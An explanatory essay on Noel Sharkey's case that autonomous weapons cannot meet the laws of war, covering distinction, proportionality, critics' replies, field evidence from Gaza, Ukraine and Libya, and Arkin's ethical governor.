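# Noel Sharkey's case that autonomous weapons cannot obey the laws of war and should be banned

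## Sharkey, autonomous weapons and the rules they would have to follow

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has argued since 2007 that no autonomous weapon can obey international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war, and that states should therefore ban them all. His reasons are mainly technical. He holds that a machine cannot tell a soldier from a civilian or judge whether the military gain from an attack justifies the civilian deaths. States have discussed these weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty whose members decide by consensus.

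Sharkey is emeritus professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield. He has held posts at Yale, Stanford, Essex and Exeter, and British television viewers know him as head judge of the contest *Robot Wars*, according to the biography printed with Sharkey and Kanunnikova's interview of March 2020. He turned to weapons late in his career. Schley's *Danger, danger* (2009) reported that he became aware of armed robots in early 2007 and then spent six months reading US Air Force plans. That August he warned in the Guardian against giving decisions about human death to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid" (excerpted in The Kurzweil Library's *Robot wars are a reality*, 2007). Two years later he co-founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), an academic group. He was still its chairman in June 2023, but ICRAC now lists him as emeritus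 chair and Peter Asaro of the New School in New York as chair.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Sharkey (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems aka "killer robots"*, defined autonomous weapons as those that "once activated can track, select and attack targets without further human intervention". Five years later he gave a House of Lords committee nearly the same wording, which he traced to a one-line American definition. In the transcript, the Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), he says the important part is that the weapon identifies the target and that people have delegated to it the decision to kill. A drone that only takes off, navigates and refuels by itself is not an autonomous weapon in this sense.

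Human Rights Watch's 2012 report *Losing Humanity*, which also called for a ban, quotes Sharkey's distinction between automatic and autonomous robots. An automatic robot, such as an arm that paints cars in a factory, runs through a fixed sequence in a structured setting. An autonomous robot works in open surroundings and adjusts its movements to what its sensors pick up, but it also follows a program, so the word "autonomous" does not imply a mind or a will.

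In 2002, an American Predator drone steered itself above a car full of al-Qaida suspects, but pilots 7,000 miles away decided to fire. In *The grim reality of robots at war* (2008), Sharkey considers this ethically the same as an ordinary air strike because, although civilians die in such attacks, the people who order them have the same responsibilities as any bomber crew.

Military planners describe the difference by whether a person is in, on or out of the "loop" of finding a target and firing at it. As Human Rights Watch define the terms, a weapon with a human *in* the loop selects targets and fires only on a human command. A weapon with a human *on* the loop selects targets and fires by itself, but an operator supervises it and can override it. A weapon with a human *out* of the loop does both without human input. The second category can be hard to tell from the third. The C-RAM, an American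 gun system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar shells, gives its operator about half a second to override it. Human Rights Watch therefore count a weapon as fully autonomous if a person nominally supervises it but has no real chance to intervene.

Sharkey would allow some weapons that fire by themselves. He told the Lords that he accepts systems that "sense and react to military objects", such as the Phalanx gun that defends ships against missiles. He illustrated the boundary with Mantis, a German system that he accepts as a defence for shooting down mortar shells. Its manufacturer also advertised that it could locate where a shell came from. If Mantis then fired back at that spot automatically, without anyone checking whether the spot was in the middle of a village, Sharkey would call it an autonomous weapon.

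The Israeli Harpy is harder to classify. It is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target. It detects radar signals, checks them against a database and dives onto any radar not listed as friendly. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, Sharkey (2012) stated that every armed robot then in use had a person in the loop, yet on the same page he described the Harpy, which has no person in the loop at the moment of attack. In 2023 he called such munitions "cusp" weapons, in effect conceding that the line between existing weapons and the ones he wants banned was never entirely clear.

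### What existed in 2007 and what the planners wanted

When Sharkey began writing on the subject, ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan mostly dealt with bombs. In *Killing Made Easy*, Sharkey (2012) put their number at 150 in 2004 and between 6,000 and 12,000 a few years later. Very few carried guns. In June 2007 the US military sent three armed SWORDS robots to Iraq. These were remotely controlled machines that could mount a machine gun or a grenade launcher and cost a reported $200,000 each. In the Guardian, Sharkey called their deployment "the latest step on a dangerous path". By 2012 he had added that, as far as anyone could tell, they never saw action. One army official said that the gun had started moving when it should not have. Special forces soldiers joked that SWORDS was a "Taliban Re-supply Vehicle", since a fighter could tip it over and walk off with the weapon. The first ground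 robot to kill anyone was improvised. A US unit loaded mines onto MARCbots, small inspection robots that look like toy trucks, and drove them at insurgents hiding in alleyways.

The most important armed robots were aircraft. The Predator carried two Hellfire missiles and had flown 250,000 hours by June 2007, and it passed a million hours in 2010. The larger Reaper, which carried up to fourteen Hellfires, joined it over Afghanistan in October 2007. Crews at an air base in Nevada decided when these aircraft fired.

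Most of the weapons Sharkey wanted to stop did not exist. He was alarmed by planning documents. The US Congress wanted a third of ground combat vehicles to be unmanned by 2015. The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, told the navy and marines in 2005 to exploit autonomous vehicles "aggressively". A roadmap for ground vehicles listed "supervised autonomy" as the current goal and full autonomy as the ultimate one. Under the US Air Force's plan for 2009 to 2047, people would move from "in the loop" to "on the loop", single pilots would command swarms of aircraft, and systems would make combat decisions "without necessarily requiring human input".

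Sharkey explains in *Killing Made Easy* that the planners had a practical motive for making robots autonomous. Remote control requires many support staff, and one soldier cannot steer several robots at once. For a single soldier to launch a large attack from the ground and the air, the robots have to make some of the decisions themselves.

The same planners also promised to keep humans in control, though Sharkey gives these promises less attention. The Pentagon wrote that decisions about lethal force would remain under human control "for the foreseeable future", and Britain's Ministry of Defence said in 2011 that it had no current intention of building weapons that operate without human intervention. Human Rights Watch, which quotes both statements, welcomed them but noted that neither ruled out a change of policy. The plans are good evidence that militaries were moving toward autonomous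 weapons, but not of how fast, since the US Army came nowhere near the 2015 target.

### Distinction and proportionality

Distinction, which Sharkey often calls "discrimination", is the rule that attackers may target only combatants and military objects. They may not target civilians or combatants who are out of the fight, or *hors de combat*. *Targeting people* (Brehm 2019) lists these combatants as anyone in the enemy's power, anyone left defenceless by unconsciousness, shipwreck, wounds or sickness, and anyone who has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Armies may not fight on the basis that there will be no survivors, and attackers must do "everything feasible" to verify that the law does not protect their target. Attackers therefore have to do more than tell combatants from civilians, because a soldier who is a lawful target can become protected as soon as he raises his hands.

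Article 50 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, defines a civilian only negatively, as any person who does not belong to certain categories listed in other articles. These categories cover the armed forces of a party to the conflict, militias and organised resistance groups that meet set conditions, forces loyal to a government the enemy does not recognise, and inhabitants who spontaneously take up arms against an invader. Sharkey paraphrases this as saying that a civilian is someone who is not a combatant.

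Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". A civilian population keeps its civilian character even when there are fighters among it, so having some insurgents in a village does not make the village a target.

A camera cannot identify any of these categories from a person's appearance alone. Richard Moyes of the disarmament group Article 36, who gave evidence alongside Sharkey in 2023, told the Lords that whether someone is a lawful target depends on context, and that carrying a gun does not by itself make a person a lawful target.

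Even when the target is lawful, an attack must be proportionate, meaning that the expected civilian harm must not be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. Sharkey (2009), in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, takes his wording of the rule from the US Army's counterinsurgency manual. He traces the idea to Thomas Aquinas and the doctrine of double effect, which holds that a person may sometimes cause a harm they foresee but do not intend. The rule does not forbid all civilian deaths, and it sets no numerical limit on them. The attacker must weigh the harm against the advantage before the attack, when both are still predictions.

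In the same paper Sharkey writes that the law could allow a robot to make "lethal errors" as long as civilian casualties stayed proportionate to the military gain. This confuses the two rules. Proportionality covers incidental harm from an attack on a lawful target, such as the death of a chaplain when a warship is sunk. It does not permit a machine to pick out a civilian and fire at her, however great the advantage elsewhere. The mistake makes the law sound more permissive towards robots than it is, so correcting it helps Sharkey's case.

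### The main papers

Sharkey made the argument in a run of short papers, several of which reuse the same passages almost word for word. These are the main ones:

- *Grounds for Discrimination* (2008), in the defence journal *RUSI Defence Systems*, is about distinction. Sharkey later cited it for a forecast that robots over the next 25 years would at best resemble the BLU-108, an American submunition whose warheads detect hot vehicles but cannot tell military ones from civilian ones.
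- *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009) sets distinction and proportionality side by side and proposes that robots should have to pass an "innocents discrimination test".
- *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), in the *Journal of Military Ethics*, follows the American plans for a staged move to full autonomy. It draws a warning from drones, which had made it easier for intelligence agencies to carry out targeted killings of doubtful legality.
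- *Killing Made Easy* (2012) puts robots at the end of a long line of weapons, from stones and bows to bombers, that let people kill from further away.
- *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, has the fullest legal version of the argument. Much of it attacks the vocabulary of Ronald Arkin, a roboticist who proposed software to keep robots within the laws of war and who wrote of robots that could be more "humane" than soldiers.
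- *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018), a working paper for ICRAC, belongs to his later work, which asks what the person in charge of a weapon must be able to do. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) adapted a scale of his with five levels of control. At the top, a person selects the target and starts the attack. Further down, a program suggests targets, then selects one for a person to approve, then attacks unless a person stops it. At the bottom, the program acts alone.

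### The argument in outline

Sharkey's demands have become stricter over the years. Scientific American reported his early proposal for a global ban until autonomous weapons could comply with the rules of war. In 2009 he wanted states to "severely restrict or ban" deployment until they had discussed how such weapons might be tested. By 2012 he was calling for a total ban on both development and use.

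The grounds have shifted too. In 2008 he also objected that autonomous robots are outside the control of the chain of command, a complaint that is not among the three main issues of the 2012 paper. By 2020 he was giving three lines of argument: the weapons could not be guaranteed to comply with the law, delegating life-and-death decisions to a machine is an affront to human dignity, and swarms of them could set off wars by accident. The last, he told Kanunnikova, worried him most. The legal argument is the oldest and most detailed of these, and in the form it takes in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* it runs as follows:

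1. International humanitarian law requires distinction and proportionality in every attack.
2. Robots can do neither. They lack the sensors, the usable definition of a civilian and the common sense that distinction takes, and they lack the awareness of a situation that proportionality takes.
3. No result shows that they will. Sharkey does not claim to have proved it impossible, and he allows that some unforeseen discovery could change his mind. His claim is that nobody may rely on such a discovery when civilian lives depend on it.
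4. Nobody could properly answer for their errors. A robot is not an agent that anyone can hold responsible, and the blame would scatter among the commander, the programmer, the manufacturer and the officials who chose to deploy it.
5. States should therefore ban autonomous lethal targeting, including its development.

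## Can a machine tell a combatant from a civilian?

Sharkey argues that robots cannot tell combatants from civilians because they lack adequate sensors, a definition of "civilian" that a programmer could code, and the battlefield awareness and common sense that soldiers rely on when appearances mislead.

### What robots lack, in Sharkey's account

A robot's cameras, lasers, sonars and heat sensors may show that something is a human being, but Sharkey thinks they show little else. Laboratory systems in 2012 could recognise still faces, but he doubted that they would be much use on moving people in the confusion of battle, since British teenagers evaded surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

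Some weapons have what Sharkey calls a "weak form of discrimination". The Harpy, an Israeli munition that dives onto unfriendly radars, can distinguish one radar signal from another, but it cannot tell whether the radar is at an anti-aircraft site or on the roof of a school.

Sharkey makes a similar point about the BLU-108 submunition in *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, which restates his case from a year earlier in *Grounds for Discrimination*. The BLU-108 comes down by parachute and throws out four warheads, each with an infrared sensor that finds hot objects and a laser that measures their profile. Dropped on a town, it would destroy buses, cars and lorries. He writes that only the judgement of the people who choose where to drop it keeps it within the law. It also reaches no further than 820 feet in any direction, whereas a mobile robot can travel as far as its fuel or battery allows.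 In 2008 the US Air Force asked for submunitions that could "reacquire" a moving target. Sharkey imagined one chasing a truck that overtook a school bus, then locking onto the bus.

Sharkey argues that a programmer could instruct a robot "if civilian, do not shoot", but the robot would still have to work out who is a civilian, and the 1977 protocol defines civilians only as people who are not combatants.

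Better sensors would not be enough either, because much of what matters is not visible. Sharkey gives the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and insurgents burying their dead. People understand such scenes because they have a "theory of mind", an ability to work out what others intend and are likely to do. The children are the stronger example, since a camera cannot detect that their rifles are empty or that they have no choice. The burial is weaker because the law may permit an attack on the mourners, even though many soldiers would find it repugnant. As Wood (2025) points out in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, members of an organised armed group who fight continuously are lawful targets anywhere and at any time.

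### Learning from examples

Sharkey's point about definitions has aged worst. He compared a program to a knitting pattern or a recipe, in which the programmer has to spell out every step. Engineers now mostly build image classifiers by showing a neural network many pictures that people have labelled "tank" or "bus". The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its answers match the labels, without anyone writing a definition of a tank. So the lack of a codable definition of "civilian" does not prove that a machine cannot recognise one.

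Some of the difficulty lies in labelling the training images. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, observes that in many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour, and that telling which of them are combatants often takes political knowledge. Two men with the same clothes and rifle may therefore need different labels. Whoever labels their photographs has to guess or consult other intelligence, and a network trained on guesses learns to reproduce them.

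Unfamiliar cases are a second problem. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman, a member of ICRAC, told a CCW meeting that machine learning does not solve it. *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction* (Suchman, 2016) argues that learning algorithms still depend on data in formats that people have specified beforehand, while soldiers have to act in situations that nobody could list in advance. Their opponents also try hard to be unpredictable. For example, if a classifier looks for rifles, fighters have a reason to hide them.

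Intentions matter less than Sharkey supposed, because the legal tests often concern conduct. A soldier who surrenders must show that intention clearly, for instance by laying down his arms and raising his hands, and Wood argues that attackers have no duty to guess at secret wishes. Where fighters wear no uniform, he would have a machine treat each person as a civilian until that person points or fires a weapon at people the machine must protect. That rule would spare the child and the burial party in Sharkey's examples without requiring a theory of mind. Wood accepts that it would also miss lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by mobile phone and people who lay roadside bombs, all of whom can be lawful targets. The machine would still have to interpret some of what it sees, since a man shooting at soldiers and a man shooting at thieves may look alike from the air.

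### How the forecasts have held up

In 2012 Sharkey expected machines to achieve at most "some limited sensory and visual discrimination" within the next fifty years, and only in narrowly constrained circumstances. But four years later Sparrow, who also wants autonomous weapons prohibited, wrote that existing systems could already reliably distinguish military from civilian machines in settings such as air combat.

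The evidence is thinner for recognising people. Sparrow thought that a robot doing a Predator's job in Afghanistan would have to tell an assault rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella. Nine years later, in a defence of autonomous weapons, Wood still imagined a drone mistaking mops for rifles. He says that machines can already match clothing to an enemy uniform, but he cites a 2016 think-tank report and a 2020 law article and gives no error rate. He also says that machines can reliably recognise surrender, but in his footnote he writes only that certain South Korean sentry systems "are claimed" to do so. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Kevin Jon Heller, a lawyer on Wood's side of the argument, says he has had to answer critics who find him too optimistic about the technology.

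Sharkey went further on common sense and suspected that human-level discrimination might be "computationally intractable", a computer science term for problems where the work grows so fast with the problem's size that no practical computer could finish it. He offered no proof, and one would be surprising, since human brains manage the task. He added that no research result suggested otherwise. Suchman repeated this in 2016, but it is no longer true. AI models that take in both images and text can describe a photograph of a funeral or recognize that the person holding a gun is a child.

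Sharkey's narrower claim, that nobody could rely on such a "black swan event" where innocent lives were at stake, has held up better. A commander cannot tell from success with clear photographs how often a small drone will be wrong when its camera is shaking, the street is full of smoke and the people below are trying to deceive it.

### The lawyers' reply

Michael Schmitt, who chaired the international law department at the US Naval War College, thinks critics of autonomous weapons confuse two bodies of law. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) distinguishes weapons that are unlawful in themselves, such as biological weapons, from lawful weapons used unlawfully. Iraq's SCUD missiles in the Gulf War of 1990–91 were too inaccurate to hit a military target inside a city, so firing them at cities was a crime, but using them against troops in open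 desert was lawful.

By this reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot recognise civilians may be lawful where there are none. Schmitt's examples are a tank formation in a remote desert and warships far from shipping routes. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, add that such a weapon must be unable to leave the area, and arguably must also stop after a set time, because few places stay empty of civilians for long.

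They write that a weapon meant for attacking people in towns must be able to distinguish civilians from combatants, or else it is indiscriminate in itself. Despite the tone of their reply, they accept Sharkey's legal standard in the case that worried him most and disagree with him about the technology. They quote his remark that current sensors can "just about tell us that something resembles a human" and call it pessimistic. Their list of what modern sensors can do, from measuring an object's speed and shape to intercepting its communications, mostly concerns vehicles and equipment.

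They also point to human error. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner that they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. The case is good evidence that people under stress misread instruments, but it does not show that the computers alone would have identified the aircraft as civilian.

Sharkey anticipated the argument about settings. In 2009 he wrote that if armies could restrict robots to a "kill box", the military term for a bounded area of attack, the law could treat their use like a bombing mission. He also accepted that in a war between clearly uniformed armies the problems "might not be much different" from those of ordinary bombing. He set that case aside because "the whole point" of robot weapons was to fight insurgents. This was reasonable during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, but it is much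 less so after years of war between the armies of Russia and Ukraine.

Sparrow makes the same concession in more detail. He notes that few civilian vessels travel underwater, and that tanks, artillery and combat aircraft have distinctive shapes and radar or heat signatures. In these restricted domains, he writes, the claim that autonomous weapons will never tell military from civilian objects "simply looks false", and he concludes that such weapons are not "inherently indiscriminate". He agrees with the critics that, for the foreseeable future, the weapons will not be able to make this distinction when fighting insurgents or infantry in cities.

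One of Sparrow's easy domains is the destruction of air defences, which is what the Harpy is designed to do. Sharkey's example of a radar on a school roof falls within this domain, and Wood acknowledges that missiles of this type may home in on civilian radar stations. A radar is easy to recognise, but someone still has to know what surrounds it. Sparrow accepts this, and would therefore require either a weapon that can detect nearby civilians or an area that civilians have left.

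Wood takes the lawyers' argument furthest. He says the rule of distinction binds people, not their equipment, and that nobody expects a rifle to discriminate. He imagines a commander who can attack a city headquarters with either a bomb or a small armed drone. Five to ten civilians work in the building, and the bomb would kill them all. The drone recognises combat dress well but weapons less well, mistaking brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, and would probably kill three to five of the civilians. Wood concludes that the commander would normally have to choose the drone.

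An obvious objection is that the drone picks out a cleaner and fires at her, which the rule of distinction forbids however few such deaths there are. Wood answers that only people can carry out attacks, and that the commander has aimed at the headquarters while the drone executes a process, much as a shell follows its path. This answer depends heavily on the example, in which a person has already identified a military objective, a building full of soldiers. If the commander instead sends the same drone through a residential district to look for armed men, there is no military objective until the classifier picks someone out, and its mistakes are then mistakes about whom to attack.

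### The same classifier in two places

How far a classifier's labels can be trusted depends heavily on where it is used. Suppose, with invented figures, that a classifier correctly identifies 95% of combatants and 95% of civilians. It scans 1,000 people in a town, where 20 of them are combatants, and 1,000 on a front line, where 900 are.

| Setting | Combatants flagged | Civilians flagged | Civilians as a share of those flagged |
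|---|---|---|---|
| Town: 20 combatants, 980 civilians | 19 | 49 | 72% |
| Front line: 900 combatants, 100 civilians | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |

The classifier finds nearly every combatant in the town, but most of the people it flags are civilians, because 5% of the civilians is more people than 95% of the combatants. If a fraction *p* of the people are combatants and the classifier is right with probability *a* about each group, the civilian share of those flagged is (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) / [(1 − *a*)(1 − *p*) + *a* *p*]. To bring that share down to 5% in the town while still finding 19 of the 20 combatants, the classifier could flag only one of the 980 civilians, so it would have to be right about civilians 99.9% of the time.

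The town example supports Sharkey, because a machine with an impressive score would still mostly kill civilians in the kind of war he was writing about. The law also requires attackers to hold fire in case of doubt. Schmitt explains that the doubt must be enough to make a reasonable attacker hesitate, and he admits that a threshold based on human reasonableness is hard to turn into an algorithm. Few reasonable attackers would fire if they knew their target was probably a civilian.

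The front-line case supports the lawyers, because the same machine makes few mistakes about civilians there. But many soldiers at the front are wounded. If 100 of the 900 soldiers are unconscious and the classifier goes by uniform, it will flag 95 of them, and about 12% of all the people it flags will be protected by law. Sparrow sees no easy way round this, because a computer may be unable to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush. Wood replies that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. Infantry clearing a trench must spare a man they can see is helpless, while the pilot of a fast jet, who cannot see him, has no such duty. This reply has an awkward result for robots, because the duty to spare the wounded is then weaker for a drone with a poor camera than for one with a good camera. Wood tries to limit this problem by arguing that a commander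 may send a drone with poor sensors only on a narrower range of missions.

The arithmetic also applies to Sharkey's "innocents discrimination test". He did not say what the test would involve. A single pass mark would mean little, because a score of 95% is tolerable in one place and disastrous in another. Testers would have to specify where the weapon would operate and who would be there, and include the wounded in the test.

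Suchman doubts that such testing is possible. She draws on the computer scientist David Parnas's criticism of American missile defence in the 1980s. Simulations can check whether software follows its specification, she says, but only repeated trials in realistic conditions can show whether the specification suits the battlefield. She thought such trials impossible for complex, deadly weapons. Cheap drones weaken her argument, because an army that flies thousands of them can film what they hit, although the film will not always show who the dead were.

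### Evidence from the field

Much of the military AI in the news recommends targets and leaves the attack to people. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in April 2024 that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. They said an internal check had found it wrong in about 10% of cases, and that they often spent around twenty seconds on a name before approving a strike. If the 10% held for the whole list, some 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon in Sharkey's sense, because a person approved each attack, but the officers' account suggests that such approval can involve very little scrutiny.

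The pilots of many attack drones in Ukraine choose a vehicle, and software steers the drone onto it if jamming cuts the radio link. Schmitt and Thurnher would call such a weapon semi-autonomous, since a person has selected the target. Wood reports that increasingly autonomous systems have also been widely used in the war, and that most autonomous weapons now in service or development anywhere are designed to destroy equipment. But even identifying military equipment is harder than his argument implies. By his own account, both armies are so short of vehicles that they use civilian ones to carry supplies, evacuate the wounded and mount fast assaults. A classifier that recognizes tanks by their outline cannot determine whether a van holds an assault squad or casualties.

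The best-known possible case of an autonomous attack on people occurred in Libya. In 2020 forces of the UN-recognised government, with Turkish support, drove Khalifa Haftar's troops back from Tripoli. A UN panel of experts reported in March 2021 that drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating soldiers. The International Committee of the Red Cross reprints the panel's paragraph in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. Its maker, STM, says it selects targets using machine-learning object classification, according to The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time*.

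The panel wrote that the weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator. This describes what the weapons could do but does not establish that they were out of contact during these attacks, and the word "or" leaves open which weapon hit whom. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons had killed anyone. If a Kargu-2 did choose its own targets among those convoys, the problems Sharkey had described applied, since a supply lorry may look like any other lorry and retreating soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender.

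## Can a machine weigh civilian lives, and who answers for its errors?

Even if a weapon recognised every combatant correctly, someone would still have to judge whether an attack was worth the civilians it would kill. Sharkey splits this judgement into two problems and thinks computers can help with only the first.

### The easy problem and the hard one

The easy proportionality problem is choosing and aiming a munition so that it does the least harm to civilians. The US military already has software for this, known as "bugsplat". Sharkey imagines an attack near a school with 200 children, where the software might find a bomb that would kill 50 of them when another would kill them all. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all, which bugsplat cannot do.

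To solve the hard problem of proportionality, a program would have to put civilian lives and military advantage on one scale. Anderson and Waxman (2012), in *Law and Ethics for Robot Soldiers*, sketch a program that would measure the expected civilian harm and the military advantage, subtract one from the other and compare the result with a set standard of "excessive". The two American law professors think a ban is unworkable, but they call the comparison "apples and oranges" and say that no accepted formula settles specific cases.

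One way to write such a rule is to permit an attack only if *H* ≤ *k* × *p* × *A*. Here *H* is the expected number of civilian deaths, *p* is the probability that the target is really there, *A* is the military advantage of destroying it, and *k* is the number of deaths the law tolerates for each unit of advantage. Bugsplat reduces *H*. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality*, Sharkey gives reasons why nobody can fill in the other side:

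- The law supplies no *k*. Its phrase about harm that is "excessive" in relation to the advantage "is not a specification".
- *A* depends on how the war would have gone without the attack, which commanders usually cannot know. They may also mistake a political gain, such as a boost to morale at home, for a military one.
- *p* depends on intelligence that may be wrong. In 2002 the CIA operators of a Predator mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden and killed three people, reportedly villagers collecting scrap metal. In Vietnam, South Vietnamese officials put people on an American assassination list to erase gambling debts or settle family quarrels.

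The point about intelligence is the weakest, since computers are good at handling probabilities and a lying informant deceives people too. The other two points are much stronger. More data might improve an estimate of *A*, but no sensor could measure *k*, because *k* is a moral choice.

### What a commander adds

Sharkey writes of "the impossibility of proportionality calculations" and, in the same sentence, says that commanders make these decisions almost daily. If there is no metric for proportionality, commanders lack one too, and Sharkey accepts this, calling their measure "subjective". He therefore needs another reason to prefer commanders to a machine.

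In 2012 Sharkey said that commanders are accountable and can draw on experience and an awareness of the situation. He also quoted an air force colonel who asked how programmers would reproduce a pilot's "gut instinct or sixth sense". Experience does help with questions nobody thought to code, such as whether a strike will turn a district against the army. Instinct is a poorer reason to prefer human judgment. Beldon (2015), a Royal Air Force officer who wants autonomous weapons developed, objects in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* that people given identical information reach different conclusions because of fear, fatigue or ideology. A machine would at least treat like cases alike, though a bad setting would cause the same mistake in every weapon that ran the software.

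On accountability, courts have rarely examined how commanders weigh lives. Anderson and Waxman knew of no court that had held a commander liable for a good-faith judgement of proportionality before the trial of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. Appeal judges acquitted him in November 2012. Anderson and Waxman expect machine estimates to make legal challenges more common, because lawyers could demand the code and ask how its designers chose the settings. This is awkward for Sharkey's argument, since a court can inspect a number in a program more easily than a commander's private reasoning.

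The philosopher Müller (2016), in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, suggests that a commander could weigh civilian lives beforehand, when deciding where the weapon may operate, so the machine may not need to. His example is an area of ocean that the commander has good reason to believe contains only the enemy's navy. The commander's judgement holds only as long as the facts behind it do. That may be hours at sea, but in a town, pupils can leave school and fill the street a minute after launch.

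### Arkin's case for robots over soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech whose work the US Army funded, starts his argument from how people behave in war. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he wrote that he did not expect robots to be perfectly ethical but was convinced they could be more ethical than soldiers.

Sharkey relies heavily on a 2006 report by the US Surgeon General's office on troops in Iraq. About 10% of them said they had mistreated civilians by hitting or kicking them or needlessly damaging property. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% would have treated them all as insurgents. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have mistreated civilians.

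Arkin argues that robots can avoid some of the causes of soldiers' crimes and mistakes. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when it is unsure whom it is facing. Its designers can leave out anger and fear. It also need not ignore evidence that contradicts its expectations, as he thinks the crew of the USS *Vincennes* did. He also hopes that robots working beside soldiers would report any crimes they recorded, and that soldiers would behave better because they knew this.

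The survey is good evidence about soldiers but gives little evidence about what autonomous weapons would change. It mostly records the conduct of troops who met civilians face to face, and a drone that hunts vehicles does not replace those troops. A robot also does not have to be autonomous to do without self-defence, since a remotely controlled drone has no crew on board to protect.

Beldon, who agrees with Arkin, admits that the argument depends mainly on human failings and not on the "as yet unproven virtues" of machines. In a new 2022 introduction to his essay, he pointed to Russian war crimes in Ukraine, which humans had committed. But by his own account, people throughout the Russian command structure had commissioned or denied those crimes. Obedient robots would not protect anyone from such commanders, and Müller concedes that robots would commit war crimes if someone programmed them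 to.

### How the ethical governor works

Arkin's proposed software, the ethical governor, sits between a robot's control program and its weapons. He named it after James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe a prototype that they tested in simulation. When the control program proposes an attack, the governor goes through these steps:

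1. It checks that the robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
2. It compares the attack with a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the rules of the mission. A single match blocks the attack.
3. It looks for a mission rule that requires the attack. If there is none, the robot holds fire.
4. It searches the available weapons and aiming points for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians.
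5. It permits the attack only if the remaining harm is acceptable for a target of that importance.

In one test, a drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside the zone where it had permission to attack. The governor blocked the attack because one of its rules protected cultural landmarks, and the cemetery counted as one. Sharkey would want the same result in his own example of insurgents burying their dead, and the governor reached it without any understanding of funerals. But because the rule covers only the place, it would not have stopped an attack on the same funeral in an open field.

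The fifth step is the hard proportionality problem, which the prototype handles with a table. Someone rates the importance of the target from one to five, and the table gives the civilian harm allowed at each rating, from none at the lowest to "high" at the highest. The entries were hypothetical. In another test, the governor moved its aiming point so that a bomb would spare a hospital and an apartment building but might kill the people in a taxi, which the table allowed. Sharkey is right that the software itself solves only the easy problem, because people answered the hard one when they filled in the table and rated the target.

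### The guilt variable

A companion program, the ethical adaptor, takes over after an attack. It keeps a running number that Arkin calls guilt, which rises when operators criticise the robot or when the robot observes more harm than it predicted. As the number passes a series of thresholds, the adaptor switches off the most destructive weapons first and eventually all of them. The robot can then only do jobs such as reconnaissance until people review the mission, unless an operator overrides the restriction and explicitly takes responsibility.

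In the published example, a drone bombs an enemy unit and expects no civilian harm, but two civilians die and a building is badly damaged. The guilt number rises by

0.75 × [(2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75.

Each civilian death adds 1 to the score, underestimating the deaths adds 50, and underestimating the damage adds 25. The factor of 0.75 is for a mission of medium importance. The drone loses the use of its bombs and continues with its Hellfire missiles. It again kills more civilians than predicted, so the score reaches the maximum of 100 and the drone loses its remaining weapons.

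Arkin and colleagues stress that these numbers are arbitrary placeholders, but any real numbers would also be moral choices. In their version, a civilian death by itself adds 1, while a single casualty on the robot's own side has infinite weight and disables everything. The factor falls to 0.5 for the most important missions, so the same strike would add only 38.5. Importance therefore counts twice, because an important target raises the number of civilian deaths the governor permits, and an important mission reduces the penalty for exceeding it.

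### Sharkey's reply

Sharkey objects that the governor depends entirely on perception systems that others had yet to develop. He writes that the governor alone could not tell "a granny in a wheelchair" from a tank. Arkin and colleagues concede that they assume accurate identification of targets, which they describe as beyond the state of the art in most situations. The prototype was therefore not evidence that a robot could obey the law in a real war.

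Sharkey overstates his case. He says the governor has no inference engine, the part of a program that draws conclusions from rules, but the prototype had a simple one. He also says the guilt number relies on human input, but the design lets the robot compare its own damage estimates from before and after a strike.

Sharkey also objects to Arkin's vocabulary. He borrows the term "wishful mnemonics" from Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, who complained that programmers gave their routines names like UNDERSTAND and then came to believe that the programs understood. McDermott suggested calling such a routine G0034 and seeing whether anyone still believed it understood. Sharkey thinks Arkin's "guilt" is another such name and that "weapons disabler" would be more accurate.

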